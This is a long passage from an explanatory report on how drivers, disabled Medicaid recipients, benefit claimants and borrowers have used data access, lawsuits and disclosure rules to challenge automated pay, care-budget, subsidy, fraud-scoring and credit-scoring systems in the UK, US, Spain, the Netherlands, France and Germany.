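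The study came out in June 2025, more than two years after the change it examined. A union that wants to bargain over a new pay system needs the figures much sooner.

### What drivers did with the findings

After the Oxford study appeared, Worker Info Exchange called for pay for all working time, more transparent pricing and a ban on dynamic pay, according to TaxiPoint. It also estimated that UK drivers had lost $1.6 billion in a year, assuming that Uber's commission had risen from 20% to 30%. That assumption came from Uber's global figures and fits poorly with the stable 25% average in the drivers' own data. The TUC, the UK's main trade union federation, called the study the most comprehensive evidence on dynamic pay in the country. In May 2026 the TUC also called for a ban on dynamic pay, as Partington (2026) reported for the Guardian.

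The drivers' data was also used in a lawsuit against Uber. In November 2025 Worker Info Exchange sent the company a formal demand to stop using dynamic pay, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). The collective claim followed at the Amsterdam District Court in September 2026. It concerns about 241,000 drivers in the UK and six EU countries, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*. The claimants want compensation, an end to the automated pay-setting and ride allocation that they say breach Article 22, and the destruction of the personal data Uber used for its pricing models.

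The claimants hired Oxera, an economics consultancy, to estimate the losses using trip data from access requests. Stichting WIE International says that 66.7% of the UK drivers in the dataset lost income, by an average of £5,337 a year, and that 48% of the Dutch drivers lost an average of €7,508. These averages exclude drivers who lost no income, slightly more than half of the Dutch group. The court may therefore have to decide whether a driver who earned more under dynamic pay suffered any harm.

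The pooled data help with one part of the Article 22 test, because a loss of thousands of euros a year would be hard to dismiss as insignificant. The data are less useful for proving how Uber sets pay. Drivers believe the software learns the lowest fare each of them will accept. Uber denies adjusting offers to an individual's behaviour and says it uses facts about the trip, such as duration and destination. Payment records can't settle the dispute, because they don't show what Uber would have paid another driver for the same trip. The claimants would need to see the model's inputs or test the model.

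Drivers pay nothing to join the case. If they win, the company funding it can take up to 25% of their compensation, or 22.5% from union members, unless Uber pays the fee, according to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*.

By early December 2026 the claim had produced no judgment, and there seems to be no report of a union using the Oxford figures to negotiate higher pay. Uber now shows UK drivers its average share for each week, but it started around the beginning of 2025, before the study came out. A weekly average also doesn't show the larger cut on expensive trips. According to Binns and colleagues, a similar US project called FairFare, which collects pay data from drivers, influenced a Colorado law that makes platforms disclose a ride's fare, distance and direction before a driver accepts it. Drivers there can use this information to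 turn down bad offers, though the law doesn't raise what Uber offers.

### Rights to information for workers' representatives

Spain's 2021 riders' law entitles works councils, the bodies that employees elect to represent them, to learn the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions, hiring or job retention. This right applies to all kinds of employers. The law also presumes that food delivery riders are employees.

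A works council can therefore ask for the rule directly instead of inferring it from hundreds of files. It may still need those files to see how the rule affects people's pay, just as the loan applicant needed both the formula and her data. The law gives the council a right to be informed, but no power to veto the algorithm.

In an early sign that the right was being used, Just Eat's Spanish delivery business signed an agreement with the unions CCOO and UGT in December 2021 that included commitments to inform workers' representatives about algorithms. The agreement shows that unions could bargain over access to the rules, but not that a works council has used what it learned to get a rule changed. It is unclear how many other councils have asked for the parameters or what their employers gave them. The right also does little for couriers whom a platform treats as freelancers, since they have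 no works council. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that workers for the delivery app Glovo were employees, and the authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026).

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, extends rights of this kind to platform workers across the Union. Platforms must tell workers and their representatives which kinds of decisions their automated systems take or support, and the main parameters and their relative importance. Because this duty also covers systems that only support decisions, it closes the gap that the Amsterdam appeal court's reading of the GDPR left for software whose decisions a person reviews. Workers can also ask a person to review significant decisions, and only a person may decide to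 suspend or dismiss them.

Representatives of employed platform workers also have a right to be consulted before the platform introduces automated systems or substantially changes them, and they can bring in an expert of their choice. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's reasonable costs. The Oxford study's two biggest weaknesses as a bargaining tool were that it came after the change and depended on university researchers donating their skills. These rights address both. Consultation might also catch a rule like the one a Bologna court condemned in 2020, which cut Deliveroo riders' access to shifts after they had been ill or on strike.

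EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three the day before the deadline, without Lithuania. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has passed a law, so most of the roughly 43 million people who work through platforms in the EU can't use these rights yet.

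### Employment status and the power to bargain

Everyone has a right of access to their own data, so drivers can pool theirs whether or not they are employees. The directive also gives representatives of self-employed people some rights to information about algorithms. But the duty to consult before a change covers only employed platform workers, so the outcome of a dispute over employment status can determine who gets to discuss a new pay system with the company.

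In the Netherlands, the trade union FNV argued that Uber drivers were employees and that the taxi industry's collective agreement should therefore cover them. A court agreed in 2021. On 27 January 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that ruling and held that six drivers who had joined Uber's side of the case were self-employed. According to Insurance Journal's *Dutch Court Rules Uber Drivers Can Be Treated as Self-Employed* (2026), the court ruled this way because the drivers had invested in their own vehicles, chose their own hours and could accept or reject rides.

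The court did not decide that every Uber driver is self-employed. As GGI explains, the Dutch Supreme Court had said in 2025 that two drivers who do identical work can have a different status, depending on their circumstances. This complicates collective bargaining, because a union can't easily say which drivers it represents when their status may depend on whether they own a car or have other clients. Self-employed drivers may still negotiate together, since European Commission guidelines from 2022 relax the usual ban on price agreements for people who work alone through platforms. But they can't rely on the taxi agreement, and Uber has no general duty to negotiate with them. Once the Netherlands adopts the directive, Uber will have to prove that drivers whose work it controls are not employees.

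Dispatch data could affect the outcome of such cases. The court treated the freedom to refuse rides as a sign of independence, but a driver at the Oxford workshop said he felt pressure to accept because he suspected the system ignored drivers who refused. Binns and colleagues found that drivers whose pay had held up tended to accept slightly more offers, but this did not show that Uber penalises refusals. With a larger pool of files, workers could test this by comparing how long drivers in the same area at the same time wait for their next offer after refusing one and after completing a trip. If refusing led to longer waits, a court would have less reason to treat the choice as free.

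## Did revealing care-budget formulas help disabled people in Idaho and Arkansas?

Uber's drivers had to show that a decision was automated before they could ask about its logic. Americans on Medicaid have a stronger legal position when a state cuts their care, because courts treat the benefit as their property. Due process therefore applies whether a person or a computer calculated the cut.

In July 2011 the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare sent new care budgets to adults with developmental disabilities, including people with autism, Down's syndrome and severe epilepsy. They qualified for a place in an institution but lived at home or in the community with help that Medicaid paid for. The state had changed its formula, and many budgets fell, some by as much as 40% according to the allegations summarised in National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits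 in Idaho*. The state called its reasons for the cuts "trade secrets" and refused to disclose the formula, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. In January 2012 the ACLU, a civil liberties group, sued on behalf of the people affected. The case became a class action, in which 16 people represented all 3,600 or so in the program.

### From an assessment to a budget

Judge B. Lynn Winmill described the calculation in the case's main judgment, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). An assessor working for a contractor visited the person, usually with a guardian or relative present, and ticked boxes on a six-page inventory of needs. For toileting, the options were "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support". The assessor then typed the answers into a form, and the state's software, called the budget tool, converted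 each answer into dollars.

The software began with a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For a plaintiff called K.C., it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, giving $30,167.94 before further adjustments. She then had to draw up a plan of services that cost no more than the final figure.

Some of the inputs came from a separate assessment, the Scales of Independent Behavior – Revised. The assessor scored dozens of small abilities, such as copying a circle or asking for food, in a booklet of about 20 pages, then transferred the scores by hand to worksheets and added them up. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

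The budget notices already included a calculation like K.C.'s and a copy of the inventory. Participants could see how much was subtracted for age, and could object if the assessor had ticked "assistance" when the right answer was "total support". But the notices did not explain why a budget was lower than the year before, or why being a certain age should reduce it by $3,190.68.

The court made Idaho disclose more in two stages. An early injunction, a court order that stopped the cuts while the case continued, required the state to let participants copy specified documents it had used to calculate their budgets. A partial settlement later gave participants and the public a right to inspect and copy information about the state's budget methods, models and tools, including future ones. ACLU of Idaho's *Important Documents* explains that the resulting court order requires the state to give people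 their own calculations and show them how it arrived at the formulas. The settlement did not cover the assessment booklet, which the two sides asked the judge to decide on.

### The data behind the formula

The plaintiffs' lawyers also questioned state officials under oath, which revealed the worst facts about the budget tool. Idaho had built it from participants' records for 2009 and 2010, apparently to estimate how much each assessed need added to the cost of care. Most of the records turned out to be useless.

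| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Records the state started with | 3,512 |
| After removing those that were plainly wrong | about 2,200 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
| Usable by the software | 733 |

In 643 records the Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems. One record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The state did not find out at the time why its software rejected the last 265 records, but a later analysis showed that they lacked crucial assessment data. Judge Winmill wrote that the state had left 66% of the original sample unused, but that figure is correct only for the roughly 2,200 records that remained after the first round of exclusions. The state left 79% of all 3,512 records unused.

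Idaho argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result. That could be true if the lost records resembled the remaining ones, but the state's own analyst, Derrick Snow, had found that a change in record-keeping left the area around Caldwell substantially underrepresented. The judge also thought so many known errors made it likely that there were others nobody had found. The published formula would not have revealed any of these problems, and neither would source code, which is what campaigners in Spain sought for the energy subsidy program BOSCO.

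The evidence about the tool's results was weaker than the evidence about its data. A program manager estimated that about 15% of participants might need a larger budget than the tool gave them, and Snow put the share with inadequate budgets at up to 10%. From these estimates, Judge Winmill concluded that the tool would give too small a budget to between 10% and 15% of participants, or 360 to 540 people. Before the state abolished a human review called reconsideration, reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they looked at, though the people who went through it were presumably those with the most obvious shortfalls. Idaho replied that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill answered that this did not help the hundreds of people whose budgets were too small.

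Idaho never checked how many people its budget tool left with too little money. It also didn't recalculate the tool each year, although it knew it should. The program manager testified that the state had intended to test the tool regularly but had received legal advice to stop testing and improving it during the lawsuit. The lawsuit therefore delayed repairs to the faults it exposed.

Judge Winmill held that the tool was unreliable enough to deprive people of their benefits arbitrarily, which violated due process. The state's expert, Snow, and the plaintiffs' expert, Remington, disagreed about how to fix it. The judge did not settle that question, and told the state to work out a plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers for improving the tool and testing it regularly.

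### Notices and appeals

The judge's other reason was that people had no fair way to challenge a budget, an objection that would have applied even if the tool had been accurate. In 2015 the federal appeals court had already found one of the state's notices inadequate because it did not explain why budgets had gone down. By March 2016 the state was on its third draft, which let an assessor tick a box saying she had "observed or verified" an improvement in, for example, a person's ability to dress. Judge Winmill rejected this draft too, because if the assessor had relied on somebody else's comments, the participant might never learn whose.

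The appeals process had several faults. A manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined the phrase, and the state gave no reasons when it refused. Participants also needed to collect medical reports and witnesses, which most could not do without help. One service coordinator said most of her clients couldn't read the notice. Of the participants, 859 had no legal guardian and did not live with a close relative. When a lawyer asked the program manager how the state ensured that these people's appeals got filed if nobody volunteered, she replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

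The state also let participants look at their assessment booklet but not copy it or use it at a hearing. The booklet's publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said copying would cost the company money and let people prepare answers in advance. The judge applied the *Mathews* balancing test and found that the risk of wrongly cutting someone's care outweighed this harm, especially since the state could disclose only the scoring pages and restrict their use. He gave the state 90 days to produce plans to provide access to the booklet, ensure a committed helper in each appeal, and define "health and safety" in writing, along with the plan to improve the tool.

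Judge Winmill ordered Idaho to pay $400,234 for four years of the plaintiffs' legal fees. He refused to deduct the hours spent investigating the budget tool because understanding it had been "crucial to the prevailing arguments". This was about $111 per participant, which supports Citron's objection to weighing such costs against a single claim.

### Budgets frozen since 2011

Years before the judgment on the tool, Judge Winmill stopped the cuts because the notices were inadequate, and the state had to restore budgets to their pre-July 2011 levels. He later extended the injunction from the original plaintiffs to the whole class. The National Law Review reports that the injunction restored about $30 million a year in Medicaid assistance. That averages about $7,500 a year for each of the roughly 4,000 people affected by the case, though some presumably gained much more and others nothing.

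After the 2016 judgment the two sides settled, and the court approved the agreement in January 2017. Idaho promised to replace the budget tool and aimed to finish in 2019. Until then it could keep using the old one, but class members could use their earlier budgets if those were higher. Idaho missed the goal, and in December 2020 the court set a deadline of June 2022, which the state also missed.

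The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's page *About the KW Lawsuit* says that participants' budgets will stay at the highest level they have received on or since 1 July 2011. This protects people who were in the program before the cuts better than those who joined later. Newcomers have no earlier budget to fall back on, so their first budget presumably comes from the tool that the court found unreliable. Unless the state has raised it since, a budget from 2011 also buys much less care today.

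### The dispute over the new assessment's manual

Idaho chose the Supports Intensity Scale – Adult Version (SIS-A) to replace the old assessment. An assessor and the participant discuss 49 items and try to agree on ratings from 0 to 4 for the type of support needed, how often and for how long. The state planned to use the ratings to assign each person a support level, look up the services people at that level typically use, and multiply the hours of each service by its rate.

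Idaho proposed that the budget notice include every rating, the scoring key, the services, the hours and the rates. But the assessment's publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, would not let participants see the manual that tells assessors how to rate people. In late 2021 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for access only for participants whose budgets had been cut, who requested the manual and who signed an acknowledgment of the copyright restrictions. The publisher still refused, although it offered the manual for sale on its website, and Idaho asked the court for permission to withhold it.

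On 23 August 2023, in *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*, Magistrate Judge Candy Dale of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho rejected Idaho's argument that its notice was already detailed enough. The argument was reasonable, particularly since participants would help choose their own ratings. But someone who disputes a rating has to show that the assessor got it wrong, and only the manual listed what the assessor should consider for an item such as "interacting with community members". Judge Dale wrote that participants could not effectively cross-examine the assessor without it. She did not order the state to give everyone a copy, and her ruling left room for partial disclosure or for independent assessors who could read the manual and testify for participants.

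The court confirmed the decision in March 2024, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). By then Idaho had lost the SIS-A, because the publisher had given notice in April 2023 that it would not renew the contract. The publisher was willing to return only if the manual was restricted to trained assessors. Idaho never brought the SIS-A into use, so no participant could use the ruling to contest a budget based on it. The decision may matter in the 20 other states and the District of Columbia that, by the ACLU of Idaho's count, used the same assessment, though courts there do not have to follow it.

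The demand for disclosure was not the only cause of the delay. Idaho had already missed the June 2022 deadline. When it accepted extra federal Medicaid money during the pandemic, the federal government told it to run the old and new assessments side by side for a time. Idaho instead postponed the new one without asking the court for an extension. Judge Winmill held the state in contempt for this in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (31 March 2025). He did not fault the choice of the SIS-A. The plaintiffs' lawyers had taken part in the working group that reviewed it, and apparently nobody had thought to ask whether participants could see the manual.

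The court imposed a mild penalty, requiring Idaho to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one more year of monitoring. The plaintiffs had also asked for budgets based on the cost of the services in each person's approved plan, with the old tool used only for those who wanted it. Judge Winmill refused because he thought this would further delay the new tool. He added that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise settlements meant to reform whole departments.

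By then the court had granted the plaintiffs' request for a special master, an outsider who helps carry out a court's orders and reports to the judge. It appointed Ruby Moore, the head of a disability advocacy organisation in Georgia. By September 2025 the state had shortlisted three assessments and planned to have disabled people and parents rate them, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!*. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare published a final recommendation in February 2026, and in October it announced a pilot of LON, which is presumably the new assessment. The ACLU lists the case as won, but fifteen years after the cuts Idaho still seems to have no replacement in full use.

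A frozen budget also does not guarantee that someone will provide the care. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026) sets out an option to withdraw money that legislators had approved in 2022 for services under the settlement. Combined with an earlier cut, this would leave rates for one group of care providers 10% lower than in September 2025. Lower rates could make it harder for participants to find staff.

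### What disclosure added to the injunction

The Idaho plaintiffs got their money through the injunction, which they won without knowing whether the formula was any good. The state's secrecy helped them, because the judge froze the budgets on the ground that the state had not explained the cuts. If Idaho had sent clear notices in 2011, it might have been free to cut people's budgets and leave each person to appeal alone.

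Disclosure made the freeze much harder to undo. An order based only on bad notices lasts until the state writes a good one, and Idaho was getting close by its third attempt. Once the documents and testimony had shown how the state built the tool, Idaho had to fix the tool as well as the notices. That obligation has kept the old budgets in place since 2017.

Participants also gained some ways to contest their own budgets. They can request their completed assessment booklet, and the state pays trained helpers to assist with appeals. There seem to be no published figures on how many people have used these rights or won a larger budget with them.

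### The Arkansas home care algorithm

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled or elderly person on Medicaid should get. In 2016 the state started using an algorithm instead. Colin Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32.

Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, sued the state. Its lawyers, led by Kevin De Liban, learned through the lawsuit how the algorithm worked. The algorithm sorted people into groups using about 60 facts about their health, and each group received a set number of hours of care. De Liban began collecting absurd results. In one case, an assessor had recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because the foot was missing.

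More serious errors emerged as the case went on. Lecher reports that the software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. These were faults in how the software applied the official method, so no one could have found them from a correct description of that method alone.

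In state court, Judge Wendell Griffen first barred Arkansas from using the algorithm on a group of Legal Aid's clients, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). In May 2018 Griffen ruled against the algorithm altogether, because the state had adopted it without giving the public proper notice and a chance to comment. Citron had complained of the same omission in other states' software. The coding errors may have made Griffen more willing to act, but the ruling did not depend on them.

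A state can fix this kind of defect by consulting properly, so the victory gave claimants less lasting protection than the finding against Idaho's tool. Arkansas switched to a different assessment in 2019, with standard times for each care task. A later federal suit, *Elder v. Gillespie*, was again about notices. People who had lost their care argued that state officials had not properly told them why, and in 2022 an appeals court let that claim go ahead.

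### Why these claimants could fight the cuts

Disabled people in both states already had a benefit that the state was trying to reduce. Due process protected that benefit as property, just as it later protected teachers in Houston whose jobs depended on secret performance scores. The loan applicant in the earlier example has no such property, because nobody owes her a loan. Because the benefits were already being paid, the judges in Idaho and Arkansas could also order the states to keep paying for the same care while the lawyers investigated, whereas an Uber driver who loses an account has no income from it during a lawsuit.

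The claimants also had lawyers who could demand documents, question officials and, in Idaho, call on a statistician. Very few people could have paid for this themselves, and no one could have learned from their own file alone that somebody else's record contained a $24 million budget or that a coding error affected hundreds. Because the lawyers acted for a group, the investigation was worthwhile and, in Idaho, the judge could extend the freeze to people who had never complained.

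Both states can still reduce spending on care. Judge Winmill rejected the argument that the budget limits discriminated against people with developmental disabilities, and he refused to rule that every reduction made for budgetary reasons would unlawfully put them at risk of being institutionalized. If Idaho's next tool is reliable and its notices are clear, the state can use it to set lower budgets than those it has had to maintain since 2011.

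## Has access to code and risk models helped benefit claimants in Europe?

In Spain, Civio, a non-profit that combines journalism with campaigns for open government, went to court to get the source code of BOSCO, the program that determines who gets a discount on electricity bills. The lawyers in Idaho and Arkansas learned how the states' software worked while suing over their clients' care, but no refused applicant was a party to Civio's case, and the judges could not grant anyone the discount in that case.

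### How BOSCO decides

The discount is for households that Spanish law classes as vulnerable or severely vulnerable. They apply to their electricity company, which enters their details into BOSCO on a government website. The program checks whether the household meets the legal conditions and shows a green or red flag, which the company must follow.

This design keeps applicants' finances private from their electricity supplier, but the supplier also can't tell them why BOSCO refused them. The program gives a reason only when it could not complete the check. Applicants who disagree can complain to the consumer authorities, but they have to guess what to dispute.

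The government launched BOSCO in November 2017. According to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were getting the discount, although the previous government had expected 2.5 million. Civio blamed the complicated application process, the lack of information about refusals and faults in the software. The figures don't show how many people BOSCO wrongly refused, since many of those without the discount may never have applied.

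### What Civio found without the code

Civio and Spain's markets and competition regulator built a simpler online eligibility calculator, which Civio says has helped more than 300,000 people. People could also compare the calculator's answer with BOSCO's. Dozens called Civio to say that BOSCO had wrongly refused them.

A disagreement between the two programs could come from a supplier's typing error, outdated tax records, Civio's reading of the law or a wrong rule in BOSCO. To find out which, Civio wrote to the ministry responsible on 17 September 2018. According to the first court's judgment, published by the Consejo de Transparencia (2021), Civio requested BOSCO's technical specification, test results, the source code then in use, and any other documents that would explain how the program worked.

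The ministry did not reply. Civio complained to the transparency council, the public body that reviews refusals of information. In February 2019, the council told the ministry to hand over everything except the code. Civio has since published documents including a functional analysis, which describes what the program is supposed to do, and a set of use cases.

The documents were enough for Civio to establish that BOSCO was turning down eligible people. Civio later told the courts that the software wrongly refused widows and made large families give a consent that the rules did not require. The judges recorded these as Civio's allegations and did not decide whether they were correct. Civio says it worked with the authorities to reduce the problems, but it has not said how many households got the discount as a result.

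Civio still wanted the code because a functional analysis can reveal only design errors, not programming mistakes like the one involving cerebral palsy in Arkansas.

### The refusals in the lower courts

Civio sued in 2019, arguing that BOSCO's code was in effect a legal rule, which Spanish copyright law does not protect. In December 2021 a Madrid court ruled against Civio. The court accepted the transparency council's view that the code was the state's intellectual property, and added that disclosure would make the system easier to attack.

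Civio appealed to the National Court and lost again in April 2024. The judges relied heavily on a report by the government official whose unit ran BOSCO. He warned that an attacker who studied the code might find an unknown weakness and use it to reach the data of applicants, some of whom are disabled or victims of domestic violence. The attacker might also send fraudulent messages in the ministry's name. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code validating electricity* (2024) reported with some disbelief his warning that the attacker might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrencies. The court criticised Civio for not producing its own technical evidence to rebut the report.

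The National Court also adopted the government lawyer's argument that the lawfulness of a refusal depends only on whether the household meets the legal conditions, whatever the software did. Judges can therefore review a refusal without looking at the program. This is true of a single refusal that somebody brings to court, but it is less reassuring about the refusals that nobody contests, which are probably the majority when the sum at stake is a discount on an electricity bill.

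### The Supreme Court's judgment

By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the transparency council had changed its position on algorithms and no longer opposed Civio. At the hearing in July 2025, Civio conceded that copyright covered the program and said that if it could not have all the code, it would settle for the part that makes the decision.

The Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ruled in its favour on 11 September 2025 in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). Under Spain's transparency law, an interest such as intellectual property or public security does not automatically defeat a request. A public body must weigh the harm that disclosure would do against the interest in access, and the exceptions must be read narrowly. The Supreme Court found that the National Court had not weighed the two.

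On intellectual property, the judges agreed with the government that BOSCO is a computer program and not a legal rule. But copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and the state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty, not to compete in a market. The court thought the ministry could easily reduce the remaining risk of unauthorised use, for example by forbidding Civio to circulate the code or making it sign a promise to keep it confidential.

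The security objection was harder to reject, because the Supreme Court could not reopen the finding that disclosure increases the risk of attack. But the government's own evidence, from Spain's National Cryptologic Centre, was that revealing source code makes the weaknesses of any application more serious. The judges reasoned that if this were enough to justify a refusal, nobody could ever obtain any public body's code. They also noted that the code contains no personal data, that outside experts can find weaknesses as well as exploit them, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

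Several features of BOSCO weighed in favour of access. It decides without human involvement and gives no reasons. Its decisions concern people who struggle to pay for electricity, and one error has a "multiplier effect" across everyone in the same position. Spain also had no independent authority to check that such programs work properly. The court held that the ministry's functional explanation was not enough because Civio needed the code to check in detail that the program follows the law.

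The Supreme Court declared that Civio has a right to the code and ordered the government to provide it. It set no deadline and, unlike the Amsterdam order against Uber, no penalty payment. Each side had to pay its own costs in the Supreme Court, whereas Idaho had to pay the lawyers who exposed its budget tool.

### Was the code necessary?

Some Spanish lawyers welcomed the ruling but thought the court had misunderstood the problem. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, argues that nobody needs the code to show that BOSCO made a mistake. The law lists the conditions for the discount and leaves no room for judgment, so a rejected applicant can prove the mistake by showing that she meets them. In his view, the serious failings were that BOSCO's refusals came without reasons and that no official checked them. An official who compared the refusals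 with the applications would soon have noticed the errors.

He is right about individual applicants. A widow whom BOSCO refused would gain far more from one sentence explaining the refusal than from thousands of lines of code. Civio's experience also partly supports him, since it didn't need to see the code to find either of the errors it described.

But his argument assumes that people know they have been wronged. An applicant who sees a red flag may well conclude that she earns slightly too much and give up. Someone who reads the code can find a mistake that affects thousands of people even if none of them has complained. The official reviewer Tahirí Moreno wants could also find such mistakes, but the ministry had not provided one.

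Spain's data protection authority had already acted on this failing in November 2024, when it treated BOSCO's answers as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR and rejected the idea that the program was merely a lookup tool. According to Tahirí Moreno, it sanctioned the ministry because applicants could not get a human to intervene, and because the ministry had not told them that a program was deciding and had never assessed the risks to their data. This decision concerned applicants' own rights more directly than the Supreme Court's did. Yet after the Court's 2025 judgment, Tahirí Moreno wrote that BOSCO was still refusing people without any official checking the result or hearing them first.

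### After the judgment

Civio won its case almost exactly seven years after requesting the code. In its report on 2025, Civio said that it still did not have the code at the end of the year, and it made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. Civio's case-file page, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, still listed no code in August 2026. On that page, Civio described the judgment as allowing it to check for further errors, which suggests that it had not yet done so.

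There seems to be no public record that the ministry has since delivered the code, that anyone outside the government has examined it, or that the judgment has led the ministry to reassess any household it had refused. The ministry may have handed over the code under a duty of confidentiality, and Civio may still be studying it, but Civio would have good reason to announce that it had received the code.

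Even prompt delivery of the code would have come late for the people who called Civio in 2018, who lost the discount in years when energy prices rose sharply. Civio had asked for the version "currently in production", and if the ministry has since corrected the program, today's version may not show why it refused them. To claim for those years, an applicant would need the old version, or just proof that she met the conditions at the time.

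Spanish authorities are often slow to comply with rulings in favour of access. Civio counted 324 such rulings that the central government had failed to follow between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at regional and local level. In August 2026, *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) announced a €25,000 grant to Civio from the Digital Freedom Fund, which finances lawsuits over digital rights. Civio will use the money to request other agencies' algorithms, including ones used in social security and public employment services, record the arguments agencies give for refusing, and take two or three cases to court.

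The precedent should make those cases easier. Anyone in Spain can request public information without giving a reason, so a refused applicant or her lawyer could rely on the judgment, just as Civio could. An agency can no longer refuse a request just by citing copyright or security. It can still argue that the balance is different in its own case, for instance because a private company owns the software, although the Supreme Court's suggestions about confidentiality seem to answer that objection too. The court is also due to decide whether the Madrid region must disclose the code it uses to draw lots for the panels that select civil servants.

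### Why risk models are harder to contest

The law states who should get the discount, so a reader can check whether each condition in BOSCO's code matches it. Publishing the code gives little help to cheats, who can already read the conditions in the official gazette.

Many benefit agencies use a different kind of software, which estimates how likely a claimant is to have been overpaid or to have committed fraud. Investigators then look into the people with the highest scores. No law defines what a claimant's score should be, so there is no correct score to check it against. The claimant may never learn that she had a score. If investigators find an overpayment, she will usually owe the money whether or not her high score was justified.

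Until 2021, Rotterdam used a risk model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model through freedom of information requests and published their analysis in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, sex, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions, and was trained on records of 12,707 earlier investigations. It combined 500 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions that raises or lowers the score, so a person would learn very little from reading the trees one by one.

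But the journalists had the working model, so they could run it on invented claimants, varying one characteristic at a time to see how the risk score changed. Being a woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise the score.

These results show that the model treated similar people differently, but they don't settle whether it discriminated unlawfully. The city could reply that some groups had more overpayments. Its records were weak evidence for this, because they covered only people it had investigated. If officials had scrutinized some groups more closely in the past, the model would have learned to do the same.

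Rotterdam had stopped using the model two years before the journalists published, after the city's audit office warned of possible bias. The office could give that warning because it had internal access. No claimant is known to have won a court case over the score, and the published analysis did not identify anyone whose benefits the city should restore. In 2020, a Dutch court ended SyRI, a national fraud-detection system, without seeing its risk model.

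### The French family benefits score

France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, scores each household it pays from 0 to 1 for the risk of an overpayment. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, requested the code. The agency released two old versions, used between 2010 and 2018, but withheld the current one, arguing that cheats could learn to evade it. This objection, which Uber also raised about its fraud controls, is stronger for the CNAF's model than it was for BOSCO.

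The old French model was much easier to read than Rotterdam's. It was a formula with about 40 weighted variables, so the group could calculate scores for typical households. The group's *Notation des allocataires* (2023) reported that having a low income, being unemployed, relying on the minimum income benefit and working while receiving the disability allowance each raised the score.

The agency says the model looks for payment errors, many of them honest mistakes, and does not single out the poor. This is partly right, because a benefit that changes with a person's monthly earnings produces more errors than a fixed payment, and an accurate model will flag those claims more often. But the people who depend on such benefits then face more investigations than better-off families, partly because the state has given them more complicated rules to follow. The model's weights can show this disparity.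 Whether the money recovered justifies it is a legal and political question, and answering it also requires figures on what the investigations found in each group.

In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty International France and 13 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. They argue that it discriminates and breaches data protection law. It is unclear whether the court has ruled since. The organisations based much of their public case on versions of the model that the agency no longer used, so the agency can answer that the current one is different. If they win, future claimants could be spared investigations triggered by the score, but a family that has already repaid money after an investigation would probably have to bring its own claim to recover it.

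## What did borrowers gain once credit scorers had to explain themselves?

The French agency both scores families and pays their benefits, so a family knows whom to ask for reasons. A refused borrower often deals with two companies. In Germany, a bank typically buys a score from SCHUFA, a private credit agency, and then decides whether to lend. SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations. Blasek (2025), in slides for a German law conference, shows how this arrangement used to keep borrowers from getting reasons. They learned nothing about the score from the bank, and SCHUFA, which could have explained it, argued that it didn't have to because it had not decided anything.

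### When a score counts as a decision

A woman in this position brought the case that changed the law. In July 2018 she applied for a €5,000 loan from EasyCredit, a product of the German bank TeamBank. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96% and TeamBank refused the loan, according to the trade news site PPC Land. The score meant that SCHUFA expected roughly one in seven people with a profile like hers not to pay as agreed. TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of her having any payment problems.

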